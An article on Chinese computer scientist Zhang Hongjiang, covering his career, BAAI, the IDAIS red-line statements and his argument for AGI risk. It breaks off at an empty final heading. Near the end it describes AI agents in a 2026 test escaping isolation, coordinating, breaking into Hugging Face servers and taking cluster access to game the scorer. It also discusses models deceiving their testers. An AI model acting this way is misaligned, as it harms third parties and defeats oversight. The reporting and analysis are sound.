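# Zhang Hongjiang on AGI red lines and cooperation between China and the West on AI risk

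## Who Zhang Hongjiang is and how he came to speak on AI risk

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist and a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. He is also the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a non-profit research institute that opened in 2018. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, that some AI capabilities must be forbidden, and that Chinese and Western scientists must work on the problem together.

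Zhang is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers dispute the definition, and Zhang uses the term more loosely than some of his critics do. Existential risk includes both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A red line is a capability that no AI system should have, or an action that none should take, whatever the benefit. Zhang signed a list of red lines in March 2024 at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. The organisers name each meeting after its host city.

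### Video retrieval and a career in industry

Zhang took a degree in radio and electronics at Zhengzhou University in 1982 and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the Technical University of Denmark in 1991. He then worked at the Institute of Systems Science in Singapore on the practical problem of finding things in video. A computer can search text for words, but a digitised film is a series of still frames, which can't be searched unless somebody watches the film and types in a description. Content-based video retrieval, the field in which Zhang made his name, tries to build an index from the pictures themselves.

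The usual first step is to divide the film into shots, meaning stretches that one camera recorded without a break. Zhang, Atreyi Kankanhalli and Stephen Smoliar published a method for this in 1993, in *Automatic Partitioning of Full-Motion Video*. For every frame the computer counts how many pixels fall into each of a fixed set of brightness or colour bands. If Hᵢ(j) is the count for band j in frame i, the difference between that frame and the next is

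Dᵢ = Σⱼ |Hᵢ(j) − Hᵢ₊₁(j)|

The counts don't depend on where the pixels are in the picture, so an actor crossing a room hardly changes D, but a jump to a different room changes it a lot. The program marks a cut wherever D rises above a threshold.

This simple test misses fades and dissolves, because they spread the change over dozens of frames and no single step is large. The 1993 paper adds a second, lower threshold to catch them. When D passes the lower threshold, the program marks that frame as a possible start and adds up the differences that follow. If the total reaches the upper threshold before the changes between frames become small again, the program records a gradual transition. A slow camera sweep can produce the same pattern, so the method also measures the direction of movement in the picture to rule out such sweeps. Once the shots are known, software can pick a representative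 frame from each and index it by colour, texture or motion.

Zhang joined Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in California in 1995 and returned to China four years later, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave* (2024) by Bit Wise, an anonymous writer on Chinese AI policy for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In Beijing he was a founding member of the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia, and later its assistant managing director. He then ran Microsoft's Advanced Technology Center and served as chief technology officer of its Chinese research and development group. In 2011 he left to become chief executive of Kingsoft, a post he held until December 2016. The following year he joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm whose investments, as Bit Wise notes, include ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops large AI models. The US National Academy of Engineering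 elected him an international member in 2022 for his work on multimedia computing.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

China Daily reported that the science ministry, the Beijing city government, and leading companies and universities support BAAI. Zhang was its chairman from the start and still held the post in June 2023, when the computer scientist Huang Tiejun ran the institute as dean. Huang has since become chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan is now director. Zhang keeps the title of founding chairman.

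In May 2019, BAAI issued the Beijing AI Principles jointly with Peking University, Tsinghua University, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The principles are fifteen short, non-binding rules on the research, use and governance of AI. Most resemble rules in other ethics codes of the time (be responsible, control risks, respect privacy), but one encourages continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and another calls for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". An institute chaired by Zhang had therefore published both parts of his later argument four years before he became known for it.

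The second product is a family of large models called WuDao (悟道, roughly "awakening to the way"). BAAI presented the first version in March 2021 and WuDao 2.0 that June. The second version had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, then the best-known language model, had 175 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates WuDao's relative size, because WuDao used a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for any given input, while GPT-3 uses all of them. Still, WuDao 2.0 made BAAI one of the few organisations working at that scale.

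WuDao 3.0 followed in June 2023. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) reports that its Aquila language models have 7 billion and 33 billion parameters and are open source, with terms that allow commercial use. BAAI also launched FlagEval, a platform for testing models with more than 84,000 questions. Zhang has warned about advanced AI, and his own institute was building large models and releasing them for free.

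### The safety forum of June 2023

BAAI has held a conference every year since 2019. The 2023 conference, held on 9 and 10 June, half a year after ChatGPT's release, paid particular attention to AI risk. A deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Their participation gave the conference official standing but did not make the speakers' views on extinction government policy.

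The second day included a forum on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened it by video link. The advance programme published by Longport (2023) next listed a conversation between Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, was scheduled to close the day. Zhang was also in the line-up.

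Altman called for countries to draw up international norms through an inclusive process, and for cooperation that would let each side verify that the other was developing powerful systems safely. He thought scientists were a good place to start, because they could share safety findings without giving up intellectual property. He also praised his hosts, saying that "China has some of the best AI talents in the world," according to JW Insights' *OpenAI CEO*. Synced reported Altman's remarks in the question-and-answer session after the talk but did not name the questioner, so its report does not confirm an exchange with Zhang.

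Hinton was gloomier. He told the Beijing audience that superintelligence might arrive much faster than he used to think, and that he knew of no case of less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent ones. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and, like Hinton, a Turing Award winner, disagreed. He said that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence, and he expected future ones to be controllable because their designers would set their objectives.

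Within days Zhang told a Western journalist, Will Knight (2023), that AI researchers in China were also deeply concerned about the technology's new capabilities. Alongside this remark, Knight reported a complaint then common in the West, that such warnings can feel hollow when they come from executives who are building the technology. Many experts also thought the warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as spreading misinformation and amplifying social biases. The first complaint also applies to Zhang, given his institute's models and his work in venture capital, but it concerns his motives rather than whether he is right about the danger.

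### The IDAIS meetings and what Zhang signed

Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Zhang Hongjiang attended but was not a convener. Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤), the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, is easy to confuse with him because they share a surname and both worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

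At both the Beijing and Venice meetings, scientists spent a day or more on technical and governance questions and agreed a joint statement before taking it to influential people. In Beijing, in March 2024, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and in Venice that September to policymakers and other public figures, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Between the two meetings, Zhang also spoke to the Chinese public. At a panel in Beijing in late March 2024, alongside two other participants in the Beijing dialogue, he said that AI "may also lead to human extinction", in Bit Wise's translation.

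Other groups circulated open statements in the same years. The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The table compares Zhang's record on these statements with his record at IDAIS.

| Statement | Date | What signatories supported | Zhang Hongjiang |
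|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Making extinction risk from AI a global priority | Not among the names on display |
| IDAIS-Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Signed |
| IDAIS-Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Signed |
| IDAIS-Venice | September 2024 | Treating AI safety as a global public good | Signed |
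| IDAIS-Shanghai | July 2025 | Action against AI systems that deceive their makers | Not on the list |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Not on the list |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Unconfirmed |
| IDAIS-London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Unconfirmed |

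IDAIS's full lists of signatories confirm Zhang's three signatures. In Beijing he signed the red lines with Huang and Wang, so both past and present leaders of BAAI signed them. His absence from the Shanghai list is harder to interpret. People sign these statements as participants in a meeting, and Zhang may not have attended.

TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan and Zeng Yi as the first Chinese signatories of the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. Zhang Hongjiang is not among the many hundreds of names that the Center for AI Safety displays, but the displayed list is incomplete, so he could have signed later.

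Zhang's absence from the Global Call is the most curious, because the call asks governments for what he had asked for in Beijing eighteen months earlier. He is on neither the list of leading supporters nor the longer list of individuals. BAAI signed as an organisation, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, and Huang appears in the same group's *Individual Signatories*. Zhang has given no public reason for his absence, but disagreement seems unlikely, since his old institute and his successor both signed.

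Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as Chinese signatories of the superintelligence statement and did not mention Zhang Hongjiang. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, so the omission is weak evidence that he did not sign. The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, and the organisers published the declaration with a list of signatories. Tsinghua University's news report *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) highlights the four founders among them. It remains unconfirmed whether Zhang Hongjiang also signed.

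## Why he expects AGI and why he fears it

Zhang gave his argument its fullest public form on 24 March 2024, at the China Development Forum, a yearly conference in Beijing that a research centre of the Chinese cabinet organises. Liu (2024), in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会*, summarised the speech. Zhang defended parts of the argument that month at the Beijing panel with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the government, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. He revised other parts in interviews in December 2025 and September 2026. It has three premises:

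1. Scaling up large models leads to AGI.
2. Digital systems learn faster than people, because they can pass on to each other what they learn, so they will overtake human intelligence.
3. A system that can improve itself escapes human correction.

Zhang concludes that AI could cause a global catastrophe, possibly human extinction, unless people set limits and countries work together.

### Scaling as the route to AGI

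The scaling law is the observation that models improve predictably as their size, training data and compute (the computing power used to train and run them) grow. Zhang told the forum that a language model with a few billion items of training data could handle only some of the classic problems in language processing, while one with more than 500 billion could handle practically all of them. At the panel he also cited Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had produced a convincing clip of a jeep on a mountain road. He said nobody had given Sora the rules of driving or the laws of physics, so it must have learned them from video.

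The moderator, Zhou Zhonghe, suspected that Sora was only imitating. Zhang replied with Richard Feynman's remark that he couldn't understand what he couldn't create, and asked whether creating something therefore means understanding it. That doesn't follow, because Feynman's remark makes the ability to create something necessary for understanding it, not sufficient. Li Hang agreed with Zhang that models were beginning to learn physical regularities, but he thought Sora still processed pixels without accurately distinguishing the car from the road.

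Yann LeCun has a more basic objection, which Zhang paraphrased as the view that data-driven systems have no real ability to reason or learn and so cannot reach AGI. Zhang said that people who expect the method to hit a limit soon "are actually not real practitioners", which is a poor answer to LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. His other answer was better: "That's his definition, but by my definition, we're moving in that direction." Li Hang also set the bar higher than Zhang. He thought emotion, creativity and free will might be beyond large models, and he didn't expect AI to match human understanding and imagination within ten or twenty years. Zhang disputed only the point about emotion, which he thought a model could learn as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes as good or bad.

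A looser definition makes AGI easier to predict without making it more dangerous. Zhang's conclusion depends on whether models acquire particular abilities, such as deceiving people or doing AI research, and researchers can test for those without agreeing on what AGI means. Events have favoured Zhang's view on reasoning. By September 2026 he could cite gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad from a general-purpose model without specialised training, according to Yicai's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). He has moved towards LeCun's view on the physical world. In a December 2025 interview with the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao, reported in *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (zhangxinyue, 2025), he put general-purpose robots five to ten years away. He said they would need breakthroughs in "world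 models", which represent how physical surroundings behave, and called LeCun's research on these models promising.

He had also become more cautious about scaling itself. He said the curve was flatter than three to five years earlier but "far from reaching its limit", and that scaling had only just begun for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The journalist Li (2025) reported in *2025外滩大会* that he had spoken of a separate "reasoning scaling law" at a Shanghai summit three months earlier. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, said at the same summit that the supply of useful human data was approaching its limit.

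In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) associated roughly half of the measured progress on a test of PhD-level science questions with higher spending on running the models. On this evidence, scaling still works but is getting more expensive, so Zhang's first premise depends on investors as well as on the technology.

### The "new Moore's law"

Moore's law is the old observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Zhang told the forum that large models follow a new version of it. A new generation of models arrives every one to two years, the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. The consequences are easy to work out:

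- Training cost after three years: (1/4)² = 1/16
- Running cost after one year: (1/10)³ = 1/1,000
- Running cost after three years: (1/10)⁹ = 1/1,000,000,000

A job that cost $1 million to run in March 2024 would therefore cost a tenth of a cent in March 2027.

Prices have fallen very fast, but rarely at Zhang's rate. The research group Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks and found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Zhang's rate is slightly above the top of that range, and Epoch AI doubts that the fastest falls will last. *LLMflation*, an account of the trend by the venture capital firm a16z, also allows for a slowdown. In Epoch AI's data, matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens (short chunks of text) in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. That is a 300-fold fall in 21 months, whereas Zhang's rate would have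 produced a fall of about 180,000-fold.

Other estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues counted the full cost of completing a test, including the extra text that reasoning models generate. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* covers programming problems. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted trends to list prices without holding performance fixed, and found that prices fell steadily for cheap models but almost not at all for flagships.

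| Source | What it tracks | Fall per year | Fall over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's 2024 speech | Cost of running a model | 1,000-fold | 1 billion-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | A fixed score on hard coding tasks | 64-fold | About 260,000-fold |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40-fold | 64,000-fold |
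| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score on science, maths and programming tests | 5- to 10-fold | 125- to 1,000-fold |
| Du | List price of economy models | 1.9-fold | 6.6-fold |

Zhang's figure for training is more plausible. It implies that the cost falls 2.5-fold each year, close to the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for running models. But it can only apply to a fixed level of capability, because the best models keep getting more expensive. Du puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 at $340 million, and Gundlach and colleagues found that frontier models become 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year. Zhang accepts that the best models are getting more expensive. When an audience member at the panel asked about Sam Altman's reported plan to spend $7 trillion on semiconductors, Zhang called the sum a reasonable prediction if current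 models were to grow a thousandfold.

The argument about risk holds even without a billionfold fall in cost. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that models matching the flagships of 2 to 12 months ago now cost about a fifth of the flagship price. If a dangerous ability first appears in an expensive model, many more people will be able to afford it within a year or so.

### Machines that share what they learn

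Zhang takes his second premise from Geoffrey Hinton. A trained model is a long list of numbers, so its owner can run thousands of identical copies. Each copy can study different material, and the owner can then merge the changes so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge through speech and writing, and most of what a person knows is lost at death. Zhang added that a digital system's accumulated knowledge can be transferred to its successor. He described human learning as a nearly flat line and machine learning as an exponential curve, and said people can no longer keep up once the two cross.

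The curve is the weak part of Zhang's argument. Gundlach and colleagues note that test scores rise with the logarithm of the computing power a model uses to answer. Exponential growth in spending therefore produces steady gains in performance, which are much less dramatic than Zhang's curve. Steady gains would still cross a nearly flat line eventually, so this objection bears more on when that happens than on whether it does.

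Sutton's point about data is harder to answer. Copies that can share everything they learn gain little from it if they have all read the same human text. Sutton's own remedy may answer the objection, though. He wants AI systems to learn by acting in the world and observing what follows. Copies doing different things would have something new to share, so the advantage Hinton describes would matter more for them than it does for models that learn from text.

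### Self-improvement and the loss of correction

Zhang told the forum that a system able to improve itself frightened him more than mass unemployment. People fix a machine by noticing a fault and correcting it. If an AI system designs its own successors, each version may differ from the one its makers last understood, and the changes may come faster than anyone can test them.

In December 2025 Zhang called computing power the ultimate bottleneck. An AI system improving itself would need chips and electricity like any other AI project, which would slow it down and give people physical means of controlling it. However, Du attributes practically all of the fall in token prices to better software and model design, and almost none to better hardware. An AI system that was good at research could speed up this kind of progress on the chips it already had, so the need for compute limits self-improvement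 but doesn't rule it out.

It also doesn't follow that a very capable system would be impossible to correct, since it could improve itself and still accept being switched off. Zhang's answer is that the system may deceive people. When training rewards a model for results, he told Zhao, the model may learn to lie to get the reward, and testers can't correct a fault that the model hides from them. He has had this worry for some time. The headline quotation in the Financial Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024) was "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". His answer makes the third premise plausible, but it doesn't show that a deceptive system would cause extinction. Zhang asserts that step in his speech without arguing for it.

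The historian Yuval Noah Harari, speaking at the same Shanghai summit as Zhang, warned of a digital bureaucracy that moves decisions from people whom citizens can question to algorithms they can't see. He thought people were wrong to watch for a "robot rebellion" instead. On his account, humanity could lose control just by continuing to delegate decisions, even if no system improved itself or deceived anyone.

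### Three kinds of risk

According to Cheng (2026), in *专访张宏江*, by September 2026 Zhang was dividing the risks from large models into three kinds: bad people misusing a model, developers building malice into one, and a model with no malicious purpose causing unexpected damage while carrying out a task. The third worried him most. He had in mind the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test that July, and he said such a model "has the ability to design its own behaviors without realizing the risks".

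Misuse and malicious design both involve a person with a motive, whom the police can investigate and the law can deter. When harm is unintended, an inspector could examine the developer's intentions and find nothing wrong. Zhang expects this problem to grow as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, gain long-term memory and get better at refining themselves.

This change makes his case less dependent on the disputed premises. A system can cause unintended harm without being AGI by anyone's definition and without redesigning itself. It only has to be capable enough to find a harmful way to achieve an ordinary goal. That harm may be far short of extinction, so the argument is now easier to support but its conclusion is weaker.

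### Work without workers

Zhang thinks AI will break the pattern economists often cite in answer to fears about automation, in which new technologies destroy some jobs and create others. Industry moved people from farms to factories and then to offices, where they earned a living with the cognitive skills that AI now replaces. At the forum he said that new machines would also do the new jobs. In December 2025 he said that superintelligence was "fundamentally eliminating work itself", and he discussed a universal basic income and investment accounts for children as ways to share the gains.

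At the panel he used chess as his example. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, Kasparov expected machines to become a great help to human players. Machines now play far better than people and need no human help. Xue Lan thought the pace would depend on institutions as well as technology, because social systems strongly protect established professions. Li Hang expected new jobs, such as preparing specialised data for AI systems. Under Zhang's own timetable for robots, people would also keep doing a lot of physical work for some years, although he thinks it will eventually be automated.

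Zhang told the forum that AGI would soon surpass human intelligence in every respect, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to students. He told them to cultivate curiosity and creativity, which he said AI cannot replicate, and in 2024 he had conceded Li Hang's point about creativity and free will. If AI does become creative, the advice is wrong. If it doesn't, some work will remain for people, and it will probably be harder for AI systems to invent better versions of themselves.

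### Talent, chips and China

If scaling leads to AGI, the countries with the most compute have an advantage, and US export controls restrict China's access to the best AI chips. When an audience member asked about the chip ban in March 2024, Li Hang called the shortage of computing power a relatively short-term problem. Zhang said China had many ways to make up for missing data and that the next step was talent. He cited a Stanford ranking of AI publications in which Chinese institutions took the top nine places and MIT came tenth, and he wanted China to turn that quantity into quality.

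He also warned against the complacent belief within Chinese industry that China could let others build the best general models and still win on applications, as it had with the mobile internet. He argued that a model that scores 90 out of 100 at everything will displace specialised products that score 70. Li Hang replied that a small model might also score 90 on its own task, at lower cost.

By December 2025 Zhang had changed his emphasis and described compute as the ultimate bottleneck. He cited a report in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that more chips would significantly improve its models. He expected American firms to overcome the limits of their power grid. Chinese teams, he said, were good at individual breakthroughs and now had to combine chips, computing clusters and power supply into a system. He does not comment directly on export controls in zhangxinyue's account, but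 his diagnosis implies that the controls do more damage than the 2024 panel had suggested.

The later position fits his view of scaling better. In 2024 he was already describing companies fighting over chips, data centres and electricity because they believed in scaling. But talent is still part of the explanation. Du found a 63-fold gap between the training costs of GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and attributed it to model design, since computing costs about the same per operation in the United States and China. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, told Global Times that talent was the industry's greatest barrier.

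### Open models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. In March 2024 Zhang saw this mainly as an advantage. He told the panel that open models were easier to verify and review, and that every model should pass a safety certification before release. In September 2026 he warned that open-weight models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed models because they are easy to fine-tune (train further for a new purpose).

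Both statements can be true, because the access that lets an independent researcher examine a model also lets a criminal alter it. But the 2026 warning creates a problem for the 2024 remedy. A certificate covers the version the developer releases, but a user can remove its safeguards the next day, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Certification would therefore have to test how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, which is a much harder standard.

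Other Chinese experts put more trust in openness. Xue Lan told the panel that people who intend harm will find a way with either kind of model, so governments should focus on stopping abuse. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argued that security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). At the time, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models.

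### Investing in what he fears

Zhang, a partner at Source Code Capital, has denied since late 2025 that there is a bubble in AI infrastructure, and he repeated this to Cheng in September 2026. He thinks the data centres will serve a whole new digital era, and he compares AI to fire and electricity rather than to the mobile internet. He added that spending on AI data centres is no larger a share of GDP than spending on railway building was in the nineteenth century.

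Zhang's railway comparison supports his case less than he wants, because infrastructure can be both useful and overpriced. Railways transformed economies, but railway investors still lost fortunes in repeated crashes. Joe Tsai, the chair of Alibaba, warned of a bubble in American AI investment as early as March 2025 (Meyer, 2025, *Alibaba's chair issues 'bubble' warning about U.S. AI investments*). Chinese investors told Hu (2026, *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*) that their own market had a bubble, but that it was within acceptable limits. Zhang does say that particular companies may be overvalued, and he sees a serious bubble in Chinese robotics.

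Zhang's optimism about investment and his fear of extinction both follow from his belief that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. In practice they conflict, because more data centres bring forward the systems he fears. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi, another Chinese researcher who warns of extinction, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Zhang objects that if one country stops, another will catch up. He told Yicai that nobody can count on individual countries or institutions to restrain themselves, and he wants cross-border supervision. His position is coherent, but it also lets an investor keep investing until that supervision exists.

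## The red lines of the 2024 Beijing statement, and whether they have been crossed

The cross-border supervision that Zhang wants would need rules to enforce. He has come closest to proposing some by signing IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing that March. The signatories offered its list of red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, as countries had during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. They left the list open so that later meetings could add to it.

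### What the five lines forbid

| Red line | No AI system should ... | Ability or action | Words that need a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Ability | "explicit", "assistance" |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Action | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | Effect on what people can do; action, for the treaties | "substantially" |
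| Cyberattacks | be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Ability | "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | Ability | "consistently" |

When a red line is defined by what a system can do, testers can catch a violation in a sealed laboratory, before the system has hurt anyone. Such lines are also very strict, because a system that could launch a ruinous cyberattack has crossed the line even if it never launches one. The rule on power seeking, by contrast, applies only once a system acts. FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the Safe AI Forum, blurred this difference in its announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which says the ban covers developing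 systems that can seek power. Such a ban would rule out nearly every capable agent, since most large tasks involve gathering resources.

Whether an agent crosses the power-seeking red line depends largely on what "unduly" means. An agent that runs a company's advertising needs a budget and some passwords, and a bigger campaign needs more of both. The obvious test is whether the people responsible for the agent granted it the access it has.

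Whether a model "substantially" increases a person's ability depends on who the person is and what testers compare the model with. A model that helps a novice a great deal may add little for a trained virologist. Testers could compare the model with a textbook or with other models already on the market. If they choose the other models, each new release may add only a little, but the small increases could add up to one that nobody would have allowed at once. Whether a cyberattack crosses the red line depends partly on the victim, because an attack that does little harm to a bank could close a hospital.

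The deception line only covers misleading designers or regulators about the other four red lines, so a model that lied to a customer about a refund wouldn't cross it. The other four depend on this line, because regulators use tests to learn whether a model can replicate itself or mount an attack, and they can't rely on a clean result if the model can mislead its testers. It is also the hardest line to test, because catching a lie only shows that the deception sometimes fails, and a system that deceived its testers every time would look exactly like an honest one.

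Zhang himself has spoken more broadly, ruling out any deception of humans in the quotation that the Financial Times put in its headline on 27 June 2024. In the same interview he reportedly added persuasion beyond human level to the list. The Beijing statement has no line on persuasion, and its rule on deception wouldn't cover it, since a very persuasive system might say only true things. Researchers could test whether a model had crossed such a line by giving it and a skilled human persuader the same task and comparing the results. Other groups have taken up the idea. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats red lines on large-scale manipulation as a critical priority, although the participants in Athens did not fully agree on the specific lines it lists.

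### A successor written by machine

The first line also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Suppose a developer's current model writes most of the code for its next one, and an engineer approves every change. The developer has explicit approval, but it is less clear whether there is assistance. The engineer may only click a button, though people also supply the chips and electricity and start the training run. On the natural reading, the developer complies.

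The words "be able to" make the case harder to judge. The engineer's approval is a real barrier if the model has no means of starting a training run. But if approval is only company policy and the model could proceed without it, the model already has the forbidden ability, even if it has never used it.

The wording also requires approval but doesn't require anyone to understand what they approve. An engineer who approves thousands of changes a week without examining them satisfies the rule, yet this is close to what Zhang fears, losing the ability to correct AI. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, has also warned that self-improving AI could escape control. A rule aimed at that danger would require the developer to be able to explain and undo each change.

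### How the lines were to be enforced

The scientists in Beijing wanted governments to start by registering domestic AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Registration would let each government know what advanced AI it had within its borders and give it a way to stop dangerous models from spreading or running. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements.

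An international audit would check whether a country's regulations, rather than individual models, met the global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. A careful company in a country with lax rules could lose its foreign customers, which would give it a reason to lobby for stricter ones.

Under the statement, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines. It suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, which differ greatly in strength. A test can reveal that a model has a forbidden ability, but if it finds none, the testers may only have asked in the wrong way. A proof would settle the matter, but it would require a mathematical definition of "unduly", which nobody has.

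### From shutdown to early warning

Five months before Beijing, the Oxford meeting agreed on what should happen if an AI system crossed a red line, but did not define the lines. IDAIS (2023) recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, and asked governments to keep the capacity to carry this out. The Beijing statement defines red lines but has no shutdown rule. Shutdown may be impossible for an open-weight model because nobody can recall its copies. The Oxford scientists also wanted governments to register open-source copies and derivatives, but a register would miss those held by people who don't comply.

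In Venice, the scientists concentrated on enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Their main addition was a call to act before a model reaches a line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that indicate a model may cross or come close to a red line. For the cyberattack line, a threshold might be success at practice break-ins that fall well short of a damaging attack.

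A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the statement describes as a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Automatic checks would then continue to monitor whether the assumptions behind the safety case still held, and would shut the model down if it was operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

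The Venice proposal addresses a weakness in the Beijing plan, which relied on market access. A company may never sell the model it uses for its own research, but it still has to train that model, and the experts could step in at that stage.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 called for verifiable red lines and, according to AI Safety in China, for research on systems that are safe by design. A line is verifiable if an outsider can check whether a developer has kept to it. The ban on self-copying comes fairly close to this standard, but the ban on undue influence is far from it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong argues that scientists can work out how to run independent checks without exposing a model's weights or a company's trade secrets. Dong adds that it would be naive to expect verification to remove all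 politics from the subject, since where to place the red lines is itself a political question.

Some private monitoring already uses thresholds, though no government has to act when a model crosses one. The safety organisation Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026. The next month, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

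### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking skill. Each task gives an AI agent software with a weakness, which the agent is supposed to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the test on several models in July 2026, with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with each other, but they got round both restrictions.

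Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents mentioned in messages to each other were among those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data.

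OpenAI (2026) at first believed that the models were trying to get the test answers, but METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off cheating as a legitimate solution. Many had already worked out the hidden data by a shortcut, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

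The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Within another week they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

METR's inquiry was independent but had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them for the assessment but could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on analysis by AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

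### Zhang's reading, line by line

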